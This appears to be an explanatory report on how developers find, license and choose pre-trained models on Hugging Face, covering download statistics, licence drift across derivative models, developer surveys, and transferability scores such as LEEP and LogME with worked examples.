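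Being popular also helps a model become more popular. Wu and colleagues note that users can sort the Hub by either count and that models near the top are easier to find. A model that gets an early lead, perhaps because its developer is famous, will keep appearing in searches and gaining downloads, while a better model released a month later starts at the bottom of the list.

When choosing a model, the contents of its card matter more than the card's length. Test results on a named dataset provide a P(m) to compare with others, and a description of the training data helps the firm judge whether that data included anything like its products. A card full of badges and installation instructions may be just as long without providing either.

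### Family trees of models

The Hub uses the header's base-model field to link each derivative to its base model. A base model's page lists its declared derivatives by type: fine-tuned, merged, quantised or adapter (a small file of adjustments loaded on top of the base model's weights). In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used such links to reconstruct family trees for 1.86 million models. Using methods from evolutionary biology, they treated properties such as licence and language as traits that a model may inherit or lose.

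Models in the same family resembled one another more than they resembled outsiders, but two models fine-tuned from the same base were usually more alike than either was to the base. In organisms that copy themselves, random mutations would produce the opposite result, because siblings are two steps apart and a parent and child only one. Laufer and colleagues conclude that the changes are fast and tend to go in the same direction. For example, if a base model's card lists eight languages, and ten people fine-tune the model for English and list only English, all ten cards differ from the base's card in the same way and match one another.

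They found three such drifts:

- Support for several languages tends to narrow to English alone.
- Model cards become shorter, and more of their text comes from templates or automatic generation.
- Licences change from restrictive commercial terms to permissive ones, or to copyleft terms, which oblige anyone who passes on a modified version to share it under the same licence. This often breaks the terms of the base model's licence.

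Licence drift is the most serious of these for a business. Someone who fine-tunes a model generally can't grant rights that the base model's owner has withheld. If the base forbids commercial use but the derivative's header gives a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0, the derivative will pass the Hub's licence filter, and a company that relies on the tag may be infringing the base model's terms. The company can check by following the links back through each base model and reading its licence.

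This works only if the uploader filled in the base-model field. The spring report counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, but more than 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag. Some of the extra models may only mention Qwen. Others are probably derivatives whose uploaders never declared the link, so users can't trace them back to their base models.

Derivatives now account for much of what people download. Longpre and colleagues found that companies' share of downloads fell from around 70% before 2022 to roughly 37% in 2025, while that of independent developers rose from 17% to 39%. Many of these independents are intermediaries, who compress or adapt other people's models and publish the results. One of them, Unsloth, is now the third-largest source of derivatives on the Hub, after Qwen and Google, according to the summer report as Constellation Research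 quotes it. A user who downloads an Unsloth version of a Qwen model is relying on Alibaba for the training and on Unsloth for the conversion, and a test score on the original's card applies to the copy only if the conversion did no harm. (Some derivatives differ on purpose: four of the 30 trending models in October had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names, labels for copies whose makers have removed the tendency to refuse requests.)

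### Lists that people compile by hand

Since the counts are poor guides, several groups keep shorter lists by hand. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, which grew out of a newsletter's regular round-ups of new open models, had 817 models from 270 organisations in September 2026. That is about one in every 3,700 on the Hub. The editors choose what goes in and mark their own favourites. For each model they give the licence, the size and the release date, together with several measures of quality and use where these exist:

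- a score on the Intelligence Index, a set of tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis;
- Hugging Face downloads, over 30 days and in total;
- the Relative Adoption Metric, which compares a model's downloads a set number of days after release with those of leading models of similar size;
- daily traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models running on many companies' servers. It measures traffic in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

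The Relative Adoption Metric removes two of the distortions in raw counts, because it doesn't reward a model for being old or for being small. It can't correct for automated downloads, and it misses people who use a model without downloading it. Two large language models that came out two days apart in late August 2026 show how much that matters:

| Model | Weights | Downloads in 30 days | Relative Adoption Metric | OpenRouter tokens per day |
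|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 preview (Tencent) | 770 billion | 6,400 | 0.06× | 1.9 trillion |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (Z.ai) | 320 billion | 761,400 | 4.94× | 1.8 trillion |

Hy4 preview had less than a hundredth of the other model's downloads but slightly more use on OpenRouter. Its weights take about 1.5 terabytes at 16 bits each, so few people could run it themselves. Most of its users paid a provider or used whatever access was available, and each provider may have downloaded the weights only once.

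Curated lists also contain mistakes and disagree with each other. Artifacts Hub lists Qwen3.8-Flash-Next at 125 billion weights, while the Hub's own list gives 180 billion. At 4 bits per weight, the model would need about 63 gigabytes of memory by the first count and 90 by the second, which could decide whether it fits on a given machine. Adding up the sizes of the weight files settles such questions.

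The firm with the photographs would get little from this list, since most of its newest entries are large language models. timm, whose weights are also on the Hub, would serve the firm better. The usefulness of a short list generally depends on how much its editors care about the same tasks as the user. Users can judge this more easily for 817 models with named editors than for the whole Hub, which has three million models and no editors.

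### Nvidia's purchase

Hugging Face decides how the Hub counts downloads, which models count as trending and what the filters can do, so its planned sale to Nvidia matters. Nvidia's chief executive announced the deal on 3 September 2026 in a blog post, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). The price of $12.93 billion was about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue of $150 million, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*. Investors valued the company at $4.5 billion in 2023. The deal is Nvidia's largest acquisition.

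Huang's promise to keep the Hub open covers the choice of chips, software and cloud provider. Stanciuc explains that this matters because the Hub works with hardware that competes with Nvidia's, and because its neutrality is a large part of why 18 million developers and 200,000 companies use it.

The Hub also ranks Nvidia. Huang says it is the largest contributor of open models and data to the site, with more than 500 models. AMD, its main rival in graphics chips, was the only company to publish new models at a similar rate in the first seven months of 2026. Each released more than 200, many of them versions tuned to run well on its own hardware. Once the purchase goes through, AMD will be advertising its chips on a site that Nvidia owns.

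Nvidia could keep all of Huang's promises and still change the Hub to its own advantage, for example by adjusting the formula for the trending list or making Nvidia-optimised files the default download. Huang doesn't mention search or ranking in his post, but he does say that Nvidia can help improve "model evaluation" on the platform. That would give a company with hundreds of models on the site influence over how the site tests models. There is no evidence so far that Nvidia intends any of this, and it has an obvious reason not to, because developers who stopped trusting the Hub could move their files elsewhere.

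The announcement gave no date for completing the purchase, and a deal of this size normally needs approval from competition regulators first. It also set up no outside body to check that Nvidia keeps its promises. A developer who depends on a model from the Hub can reduce the risk by saving a copy of the weights, model card and licence, along with the version identifier. The copy also protects against the more common problem of an uploader deleting the repository.

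## How developers choose, license and maintain models from the Hub

The Hub's filters and counts can cut three million models down to a shortlist, but developers still have to pick one, check that its licence permits the planned use, and keep it working inside a product. Researchers have studied this by interviewing developers, surveying them and reading their code. A recurring complaint is that models often perform differently from what their uploaders published.

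### Twelve people on how they choose

Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, interviewed 12 Hugging Face users. They had written to the 50 paying and 50 non-paying users with the most uploads, so the people who replied were experienced, with between 4 and 2,500 models each. Their accounts fitted a common process in four stages:

1. Assessment. The engineer works out what the task needs (inputs, outputs, speed, size, licence) and decides whether to reuse a model at all. Three of the 12 did so because they lacked the computing power to train their own.
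2. Selection. The engineer picks an architecture, then one of the pre-trained models that use it.
3. Evaluation. The engineer fine-tunes a few candidates on the project's own data and compares them.
4. Deployment. The engineer moves the winner to the hardware and software it will run on. Trouble here can send the engineer back to choose again.

Developers measure A(m), accuracy on the target task, only in the third stage, when just "a few models" are left. At the selection stage, most interviewees looked at popularity, which they took as a sign that others trusted the model, and they commonly chose models from companies such as Google and Meta. Several checked that a language model's training data was in the right language. One refused to use a "weird architecture" even if its documented performance was higher. A more accurate model with unusual code or few downloads therefore tends to drop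 out before anyone tests it.

Jiang and colleagues also asked what information would help. The answers fell under provenance (where the model came from, including its data and training logs), reproducibility (whether someone else can get the same accuracy and speed) and portability (how easily the model runs elsewhere). Some respondents wanted a maintainer who would fix bugs, but others cared less because they planned to fine-tune the model anyway. One pointed out that known training problems in a large language model had gone uncorrected because the model was too big to retrain.

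Ten of the 12 interviewees complained of missing details, nine of differences between claimed and actual performance, and only three of security or privacy risks. Two had sometimes failed to reproduce published results despite following the same steps with the same models, data and hardware settings. Twelve interviews can't establish how common these problems are across the Hub, but Jiang and colleagues also examined 63,182 repositories copied in August 2022. Even in the best-documented task category, only 17% of models had performance claims that software could read. SpanBERT-large, the ninth most downloaded model at the time, had no model card.

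### What choosers want and what producers write down

A newer and larger study, *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face and 95 who use Hugging Face models in software on GitHub. The table gives the share of each group that rated each piece of information "critical" when selecting a model.

| Information | Users | Producers |
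|---|---|---|
| Model size | 40.3% | 51.2% |
| Documentation | 37.5% | 47.5% |
| Licence | 34.7% | 48.8% |
| Benchmark or leaderboard results | 26.4% | 22.0% |
| Which base model it comes from | 25.0% | 48.8% |
| Example code | 22.2% | 9.8% |
| Downloads | 13.9% | 22.0% |
| Known organisation | 12.5% | 9.8% |
| Likes | 8.3% | 2.4% |

Popularity appears much less important in this survey than in the 2023 interviews. The questions were different, though, and a developer can use download counts to decide which ten model cards to open without considering the counts critical. People may also underestimate how much a familiar name influences them. The survey had its own selection problem, since only about one in 14 invited producers and one in 19 invited users replied, and people who care about documentation were probably more likely to respond.

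Few users called benchmark results critical, perhaps because they distrust such figures. When users were asked for their three main worries about reuse, 42% named performance that doesn't match the claims, the most common answer. Incomplete documentation came second at 32%. Licence violations worried 23% of users but only 14% of producers.

In the survey, 22% of producers said they fully document more than 80% of their models. When they leave something out, 64% said the reason was always or often a lack of time, and 38% blamed the difficulty of capturing every detail. Only 13% cited competition that often, so most gaps apparently come from a lack of time rather than secrecy, although companies that hide their training data may not admit it.

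Users and producers also disagreed about where information belongs, with statistically significant differences for 16 of 20 kinds of information. Some of this disagreement is only about names. Most producers said they put test results in the README file, while users most often expected them in the model card, but on the Hub these are the same file. The disagreement about training settings is more serious. 67.5% of producers describe them in the README, whereas 42% of users look for a separate configuration file, which they could load directly to repeat the training.

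Test results are the most useful part of a model card for comparing models, but they are very often missing. *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (González, Franch and colleagues, 2025; latest data from May 2026) identified 5,027 models for software-engineering tasks, such as writing or testing code, among the 2.93 million then on the Hub. Only about 280 of the 5,027 (5.55%) gave evaluation results. The count probably misses some results that appear only in a card's free text, but a program comparing published scores P(m) would find none for about 19 in 20 of these models.

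Users told Ajibode and colleagues that when a model card has too little information, they search GitHub and research papers, ask other users, run small tests, or give up and take another model. Switching is easy on a site with three million models, so a poorly documented model can lose users without its uploader learning why. Users also lose out if the model they gave up on was the best one for the task.

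### How projects record the models they use

Software projects normally list the libraries they depend on, with version numbers, in a file that an installer can read. Models have no equivalent that everyone uses. A developer typically writes the model's name in the code, and the program downloads the weights when it runs.

*Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examined 401 GitHub projects that use pre-trained models for their main function. Each project had at least 100 stars (GitHub's version of likes), and the study used its February 2024 version. In 236 projects, the models were named only in source code. Another 80 mentioned some of their models elsewhere, and 85 listed them all in a document or configuration file. Only 47 projects, or 12%, fixed an exact model version.

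About half of the projects (208) used more than one model. In 149 of these, some models were interchangeable. One project, for example, lets the user choose among four image networks for judging how similar two pictures look. In 92 of the 208, the models did different jobs, such as one for speech and another for text. Some projects fell into both groups. Projects with several models documented them less thoroughly. 13.5% of them listed all their models somewhere outside the code, compared with 29.5% of projects with one model.

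This makes it slow to check whether a team uses anything derived from a particular model. Someone has to find each model's name in the code, then follow the links to its base model, if the uploader declared one. In the survey by Ajibode and colleagues, only 31% of users and 28% of producers had ever traced a model further back than its immediate parent. Nearly half of users named undocumented base models as an obstacle.

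### Adding models and rarely replacing them

Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, tracked the models used in software projects over time. They started with 4,988 releases of 323 open-source Python projects and compared each release with the next, beginning with each project's first release that used a model. Suppose version 1.1.0 loads model A in two places and models B and C in one each, and version 1.1.1 loads A, B, D and E once each. The counts alone show two additions and two removals. If the code shows that the developer swapped A for E in the same file, the researchers record one replacement, one addition (D) and one removal (C).

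They did the same for ordinary software libraries over the same releases. Models changed in 14.4% of the 2,814 comparisons and libraries in 38.1%. The kinds of change differed too:

| Kind of change | Models (1,426 changes) | Libraries (14,413 changes) |
|---|---|---|
| Added | 88.6% | 37.6% |
| Removed | 8.3% | 23.1% |
| Replaced by another | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| Updated to a new version | not counted | 38.9% |

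The missing figure in the last row exaggerates the contrast. When a project loads a model by name alone, an update reaches it without any change to its code, so the comparison misses it. Model additions were still less frequent than library additions, with a median of one every 3.75 releases against one every two. Some of the growth also comes from counting a model as a new addition when a project loads it in a second place.

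Developers explained 328 of the 1,426 model changes in commit messages, release notes and similar records. The most common reason, given for 37% of the explained changes, was to add a function such as generating images or transcribing speech, while 33% concerned testing. One project added models to check that its software split up text correctly in nine African languages, and others added tiny models so that automatic tests would run quickly. Many of the added models may therefore never be used to serve customers.

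When developers explained why they replaced a model, the reason was usually to save time, memory or disk space, as when one project swapped the speech recogniser whisper-small for whisper-tiny. Only 4 of the explained changes were responses to poor or inconsistent output. Developers may well have upgraded for accuracy without recording it, since they gave no reason for 77% of changes. But the model that projects added most often was bert-base-uncased, which Google released in 2018. The first choice apparently tends to stay in place long after better models appear, which is a good reason to make it carefully.

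The version of a model matters even more in a scientific paper than in an app, because anyone who wants to reproduce the paper's results needs the same weights. Synovic and colleagues found 1,833 cases of model reuse among 6,956 natural-science papers in journals from BMJ, F1000, Frontiers and PLOS. In 1,123 of those cases, scientists used the model mainly for testing, which means they ran it on experimental data to get new results.

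### The licence as a selection criterion

Permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, allow almost any use as long as the user credits the source. Use-restricted licences allow reuse but forbid certain purposes, such as military ones, and often require anyone who builds on the model to pass on the same terms. Some companies write custom licences for their own models, as Meta did for Llama. These often contain similar restrictions, and developers have to read each one separately. Other models have non-commercial or copyleft terms.

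Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, collected licence details for 1.63 million models and 365,000 datasets on the Hub in April 2025. They found licences for only 605,000 of the models. The other million apparently declared none, so companies have no clear permission to use them. Among the 605,000, 63% had permissive licences, 19% had machine-learning licences (the group that contains most use restrictions), about 3% had non-commercial licences, and 13.5% had licences the researchers could not classify.

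Some uploaders also require users to accept terms and wait for approval before downloading a model. In *When Models Meet Users*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) sorted 662 discussion threads from the Hub pages of 38 well-known models by topic. Access and licensing came up most often, 137 times compared with 12 for benchmarks, and the difficulties were worst for the Llama family. The sample exaggerates how common access problems are, because people mostly post when something has gone wrong and seven of the 38 models were text-only Llama models from Meta. Still, Banyongrakkul and colleagues record a developer who switched to gte-base-en-v1.5 to avoid the previous model's licence agreement and access restrictions.

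### How a restriction gets lost

Suppose a university publishes photographs of scratched and dented metal under CC BY-NC, a licence that allows copying and adaptation but not commercial use.

1. A student trains a classifier on the photographs and uploads it to the Hub with an Apache 2.0 tag, perhaps because most other models there have a permissive one.
2. A programmer writes an inspection program that loads the student's model, and publishes it on GitHub under the MIT licence.
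3. The firm with twelve kinds of defect finds the program and wants to use it in its factory. It reads the MIT licence, then checks the model's page and sees Apache 2.0. Both allow commercial use.

The firm has been more careful than most, but it will learn of the restriction only if it opens the dataset's page, which it can do only if the student named the dataset. The student made the mistake when uploading the model. The programmer's licence is compatible with the model's licence tag, so software that compares only those two will report no problem. Choosing a different licence for the program would not help. The firm needs another model or the university's permission.

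A court would not necessarily hold the firm to the photographs' terms. Jewitt and colleagues cite an American ruling that AI training was an "exceedingly transformative" fair use.

Licence restrictions are often lost between a dataset and a model. When a model used a dataset with a non-commercial licence, the model's own licence was also non-commercial in only 20.7% of cases. Jewitt and colleagues then searched GitHub for Python code that ran models with more than 20 likes, and compared the licences of the models and the code. They found licence conflicts in 17.5% of the links between a dataset and a model, and in 35.5% of the links between a model and an application.

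The 35.5% conflict rate depends heavily on how one reads machine-learning licences. In about 85% of the conflicts, the model had a machine-learning licence and the application had a permissive one. Jewitt and colleagues count this as a conflict because machine-learning licences generally require applications to include the model's terms. The rate fell to 3.2% when they applied the European Union's licence-compatibility table, which was designed for ordinary software and does not cover such terms. An MIT-licensed application that only downloads a model when it runs also does not distribute the weights, and its licence arguably covers only its own code. Jewitt and colleagues say they are not offering a definitive legal interpretation.

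Even on the mildest reading, someone who checks only the application's licence won't find out what the model's licence forbids. The researchers' software could suggest a compatible licence for the application in 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications, so most of the conflicts would be easy to avoid. But the software relies on the tags that uploaders chose, so it would miss the student's mistake if the card didn't name the dataset.

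### A tool that shortlists models

MLAssetSelection, described in *A Tool for Automatically Cataloguing and Selecting Pre-Trained Models and Datasets* (González, Cerezo and colleagues, 2026), is a web tool for choosing models for software-engineering tasks. Every day it fetches new models from the Hub and searches their cards, tags and linked paper abstracts for the names of 147 tasks, such as "code summarization". Simple word matching produces many false hits. In a similar search for the May 2026 catalogue, debugging, logging and coding made up almost 90% of the matches, partly because cards often contain lines of code such as "import logging". The tool therefore filters out known false matches and near-identical cards, then uses a language model to check whether each remaining model serves a software-engineering purpose.

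To check that last step, González, Franch and Martínez-Fernández (2026), in *SEMODS*, compared the language model's judgements with human labels for 1,346 models. They rewrote its instructions until Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, was above 0.8. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. They then tested it on models it had not seen. The dataset had 3,427 models in November 2025.

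An engineer who needs a model to write C++ code can pick that task, a benchmark such as HumanEval (a set of programming problems) and a measure such as pass@1 (the share of problems a model solves on the first attempt). The tool then ranks the models that have a reported score on that measure. On another page, the engineer can filter models by licence, size, popularity or recent activity, and export the results as a record of the choice.

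The ranking uses the scores that uploaders put in their own cards, the same claims that 42% of users in the 2026 survey were worried about. It also leaves out models without a reported score, which made up about 94% of the May 2026 catalogue. The licence filter has a similar weakness, since it would show the student's classifier as Apache 2.0.

In April 2025, a focus group of seven software-engineering researchers and data scientists evaluated the tool, the only evaluation so far. After watching a live demonstration, they rated it on a five-point scale as clear and easy to use, and were very willing to recommend it. González and colleagues plan more focus groups and a controlled experiment. Until they run the experiment, there is no evidence on whether engineers who use the tool choose better models than those who browse the Hub.

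## LEEP and LogME: predicting which model will fine-tune best

Most models on the Hub have no published result for the task a developer has in mind. Fine-tuning every candidate would show which works best, but it takes a long time. In *LogME*, You, Liu and colleagues (2021) timed this for a ResNet-50, an ordinary image network, on a dataset of aircraft photographs. It took 161,000 seconds, or about 45 hours, including the search for good training settings. At that rate, ten candidates would take nearly three weeks on one machine.

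A transferability score is a quick estimate of how well a model will do on the target task after fine-tuning. The developer runs each candidate once over the labelled target examples, without changing its weights, and computes the score from its outputs and the labels. The developer then fine-tunes only the few models with the highest scores.

The score only has to put the models in the right order, so researchers compare its ranking with the ranking by accuracy after fine-tuning. They usually measure the agreement with Kendall's τ (tau), which is the share of model pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. A τ of 0.5 means the score puts 75% of the pairs in the right order. Many papers use a weighted version, τ_w, in which pairs that include a top model count for more, so a τ_w of 0.5 corresponds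 only approximately to 75%.

### LEEP: predicting new labels from old ones

*LEEP* (Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues, 2020) proposed a score called Log Expected Empirical Prediction for classifiers, models that sort inputs into a fixed set of labels. The score relies on a model's ability to separate new categories without having labels for them. Suppose a model knows only the labels "coin" and "cobweb", and the firm with the defects wants to tell pitted metal from cracked metal. If the model tends to call pitted surfaces coins and cracked ones cobwebs, a table that translates the old labels into the new ones turns it into a defect detector.

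LEEP builds that table and measures how well it works. Let x₁ to xₙ be the target inputs and y₁ to yₙ their correct labels, and let θ(x)_z be the probability that the source model assigns to its own label z on input x.

1. Run the model on every input and record its probabilities θ(xᵢ)_z.
2. For each target label y and source label z, compute the empirical joint distribution, which is how much probability z received on inputs labelled y: P(y, z) = (1/n) × the sum of θ(xᵢ)_z over all i with yᵢ = y.
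3. Divide by the total for z to get the translation table: P(y | z) = P(y, z) / P(z), where P(z) is the sum of P(y, z) over all y.
4. Predict the target label by passing the model's probabilities through the table: p(y | x) = the sum over z of P(y | z) × θ(x)_z.
5. Average the logarithm of the probability that this predictor gives to the correct label: LEEP = (1/n) × the sum of log p(yᵢ | xᵢ).

In this example, four photographs are labelled A, A, B, B, and the table below shows the (coin, cobweb) probabilities the model gives each one. In step 2, P(A, coin) = (0.9 + 0.8)/4 = 0.425 and P(B, coin) = (0.2 + 0.1)/4 = 0.075. Dividing each by their sum, P(coin) = 0.5, gives P(A | coin) = 0.85 and P(B | coin) = 0.15. In the same way, P(A | cobweb) = 0.15 and P(B | cobweb) = 0.85.

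| Photograph | Correct label | Coin, cobweb | Probability given to the correct label | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.78 | −0.248 |
| 2 | A | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.71 | −0.342 |
| 3 | B | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.15 × 0.2 + 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.71 | −0.342 |
| 4 | B | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.15 × 0.1 + 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.78 | −0.248 |

The average is about −0.30. A model that always outputs (0.5, 0.5) gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, so its LEEP is log 0.5, or about −0.69. Scores closer to zero are better, so the developer would fine-tune the first model. A model that called every pit a cobweb and every crack a coin with the same confidence would also get −0.30, because the table only records which labels occur together.

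A more familiar method than LEEP is to freeze the network and train a new last layer. Nguyen and colleagues prove that LEEP is never higher than the average log-likelihood of the best such layer on the same data, provided that LEEP's own predictor is among the layers allowed. A high LEEP therefore guarantees that a good last layer exists for those examples, but a low LEEP does not show that the features are bad. LEEP uses only the network's final label probabilities, and a new last layer could use much more.

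The firm also needs enough examples to fill the table. With 1,000 ImageNet labels and twelve kinds of defect, the table has 12,000 entries, which the firm would have to estimate from a few hundred photographs.

Nguyen and colleagues tested LEEP mainly by keeping one source model and making 200 target tasks, each with 2 to 100 categories from the CIFAR-100 image dataset. The Pearson correlation between LEEP and accuracy after transfer was at least 0.94. This shows that LEEP can separate easy tasks from hard ones for a given model, which is a different problem from choosing a model for a given task.

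The LEEP paper also tried choosing among nine models for CIFAR-100. LEEP predicted accuracy well after retraining only the last layer, but neither LEEP nor the other measures tested predicted it well after fine-tuning the whole network. The paper suggests this is because accuracy after fine-tuning depends on a network's architecture and size, which the scores don't account for.

### LogME: how well a model's features explain the labels

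LogME (Logarithm of Maximum Evidence) uses the model's features, the numbers in the layer just before the output, instead of the source labels. A ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features per picture. Any network has such a layer, so LogME also works for networks trained without labels and for language models, which have no fixed categories for LEEP to translate. It can also handle numeric targets, such as the width of a crack.

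LogME uses Bayesian linear regression, which assumes that the label, coded as a number, is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise: yᵢ = w · fᵢ + noise, where fᵢ is the feature list for example i and w is an unknown list of D weights. How closely the best w fits the labels is a poor test of the features, because with 2,048 features and 300 examples, some w will usually fit any labels perfectly, even random ones.

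LogME instead averages over every possible w, giving more weight to those that were plausible before seeing the labels:

p(y | F) = ∫ p(y | F, w) p(w) dw

F is the table of all the features, and p(y | F) is called the evidence. The evidence is high if the features fit the labels with many reasonable choices of w, and low if they fit only with one very particular w.

Two settings control the calculation: α, which keeps the weights close to zero, and β, which is large when the noise is small. For given values the integral has an exact answer:

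log p(y | F) = (n/2) log β + (D/2) log α − (n/2) log 2π − (β/2)‖Fm − y‖² − (α/2)‖m‖² − ½ log|A|

Here A = αI + βFᵀF, and m = βA⁻¹Fᵀy is the most probable w. The ‖Fm − y‖² term penalises a poor fit, and the ‖m‖² term penalises large weights. The log α and log|A| terms together penalise features flexible enough to fit almost any labels. LogME alternates between computing m and updating α and β until the total stops rising, which took You and colleagues at most three rounds. It then divides the total by n. For a classification task, it does one regression per label, predicting 1 for that label and 0 for the rest, and averages the results.

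Suppose that, for the four photographs, the network's only feature is the coin probability minus the cobweb probability, and that A is coded as +1 and B as −1. The feature values are 0.8, 0.6, −0.6 and −0.8. The evidence is highest at α ≈ 0.51 and β ≈ 37.5, which gives a LogME of −0.23. For the model that always outputs (0.5, 0.5), the feature is always 0 and the LogME is −1.42. LogME scores can be positive, and they are comparable only with other LogME scores on the same data.

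In their main test, You and colleagues ranked ten ImageNet models on nine image datasets. LogME had a higher τ_w than LEEP on every dataset. Its τ_w was 0.7 or 0.8 on most of them and never fell below about 0.5. The advantage was clearest on a dataset of textures, where LEEP's τ_w was negative, probably because textures such as "striped" or "bubbly" have little to do with ImageNet's objects. LogME's τ_w was 0.84 on a task with numerical targets, which were the size, position and angle of simple shapes. On three language tasks, LogME put the models in exactly the right order.

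LogME took 50 seconds on the aircraft photographs, and fine-tuning took about 3,200 times as long. For a language model on a task about sentence pairs, LogME took 1,157 seconds and fine-tuning took 100,200, about 86 times as long. The fine-tuning times include the search over training settings. If that search covered the same 49 combinations as the accuracy tests, a single fine-tuning run on the aircraft took about 55 minutes, which is about 66 times as long as LogME took.

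### Simpler ways to shorten the list

Running the network to get the features took 37 of LogME's 50 seconds. Once a developer has the features, training a linear classifier on them takes little extra time, and the classifier's accuracy on held-out examples is also a transferability score. A developer can skip running the network on the data by choosing the model with the best accuracy on its source task, usually ImageNet.

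In *Which Model to Transfer?*, Renggli, Susano Pinto and colleagues (2020) compared these two approaches on 46 image models and 19 tasks, each with 800 training and 200 validation pictures. They fine-tuned every model on every task, with repeats, for 8,740 runs in total. They measured regret, the accuracy a user loses by not picking the best model in the pool. To compare easy and hard tasks, they divided this loss by the chosen model's error rate. If the best model gets 92% and the chosen one 90%, the relative regret is 20%, because the best model would have avoided 2 of every 10 errors.

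Sixteen of the 46 models were specialists, copies of one architecture trained on narrower sets of pictures, such as plants or mammals. Choosing by ImageNet accuracy worked badly among these specialists and among all the models no larger than a ResNet-50, with a relative regret above 25% on 30% of the tasks. The linear classifier was much better at finding the right specialist, but it did poorly when the candidates were different architectures all trained on ImageNet. In the full pool the two methods were about equally good.

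Frozen features seem more useful for judging whether a model's training data suits the task than for predicting which architecture will improve most in fine-tuning. This fits the disappointing result of Nguyen and colleagues, whose nine models were all trained on ImageNet. It also fits the test by Kornblith and colleagues, in which ImageNet accuracy was a good predictor among 16 networks trained on ImageNet.

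Renggli and colleagues recommend combining the two methods. A user who can fine-tune B models picks the one with the best ImageNet accuracy and the top B − 1 by linear classifier. With two fine-tuning runs in the full pool, this clearly beat picking both models by linear classifier, and it did at most slightly worse in the other pools. In the full pool, it also found the best model more often than ranking by average fine-tuned accuracy over all 19 tasks, which users can't know in advance.

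Successive halving saves time during fine-tuning itself. The user splits the budget equally between rounds, trains the remaining candidates a little further in each round, and then drops the worse half. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes it as a way to choose training settings and credits it to work from 2013 and 2016. *SHiFT* (2022), a search engine for pre-trained models, uses it to choose a model.

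With eight models and a budget of 24 units of training data, the rounds go as follows:

1. Each of the eight models gets 1 unit, and the best four stay.
2. Each of the four gets 2 more, and the best two stay.
3. Each of the two gets 4 more, and the better one wins.

The winner has had 7 units. Giving all eight models that much would have taken 56.

Successive halving works if models that do well early also do well later. *A Two-Phase Recall-and-Select Framework for Fast Model Selection* (2024) starts from this assumption and adds a correction that predicts a model's final accuracy from its past training curves on other datasets. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) found that stopping the least promising runs after 20% to 30% of training gave the best results on three of four datasets. But those runs all started from the same model and differed only in their random seeds.

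Models can learn at different speeds, so halving could eliminate a slow starter in the first round even if it would have won. Renggli and colleagues found that a short fine-tuning run had no general advantage over the linear classifier, and note that the outcome depends heavily on the architecture and the model's original training. Halving is safer on a list of four or five good candidates than on forty dissimilar ones.

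### The best score changes with the test

By 2022 there were many transferability scores, and papers disagreed about which was best. Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues (2022), in *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?*, tested whether the conclusions depended on small choices in the experiments. An experiment has three parts: a pool of source models, a target dataset, and a measure of agreement such as τ_w. They varied one part at a time over about 715,000 combinations and compared five scores:

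- LEEP and LogME.
- N-LEEP, which replaces LEEP's source labels with clusters that it finds in the features.
- H-score, which is high if the features separate the classes without repeating one another.
- GBC, which measures how much the classes overlap in the features.

About 297,000 of the experiments involved choosing the best source dataset for segmentation, which means labelling every pixel in a picture. The other 418,000 involved choosing an architecture for classifying pictures. A smaller test reversed the problem, using the scores to rank target tasks for one fixed model. The table shows how often each score was the best of the five, and its average τ_w in the reversed test.

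| Score | Best at choosing a source dataset | Best at choosing an architecture | τ_w for ranking tasks with different numbers of classes | τ_w for ranking tasks with equal numbers of classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogME | 56% | 17% | −0.78 | 0.46 |
| N-LEEP | 4% | 73% | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| GBC | 13% | 6% | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| LEEP | 9% | 1% | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| H-score | 18% | 3% | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Number of classes | not tested | not tested | 0.87 | cannot rank them |

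Each column has a different pattern, and N-LEEP went from worst to best between the first two. Agostinelli and colleagues also measured how stable the order of the scores was by averaging the τ between the orders from pairs of experiments that differed in only one part. Changing the target dataset changed the order most, with an average τ of 0.23 for segmentation and 0.62 for classification. The averages were 0.53 and 0.69 when they changed the measure of agreement, and 0.60 and 0.80 when they changed the pool of models.

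In the last row of the table, counting the classes in a task predicted its difficulty about as well as the best scores did, since a task with 90 classes is usually harder than one with five. Nguyen and colleagues got their correlations of at least 0.94 from tasks with 2 to 100 classes, so the number of classes could explain much of LEEP's success. When they used small tasks with a fixed number of classes, LEEP's correlation with accuracy after fine-tuning ranged from 0.34 to 0.76.

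The 715,000 experiments are not all independent, because they reuse about 440 fine-tuned models and any two pools of 11 models drawn from the same 16 share at least six. This overlap probably makes the results look more stable across pools than they would be with new models. It doesn't affect the differences in results between target datasets, and those matter more to a user, whose dataset is always new.

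### Replies to the objection

Agostinelli and colleagues average over many experiments, which produces a clear best metric for each kind of problem. Based on their results, a user choosing among architectures for a classification task could use N-LEEP. But the best metric changes with the kind of problem, and real pools of models tend to vary in both architecture and source dataset.

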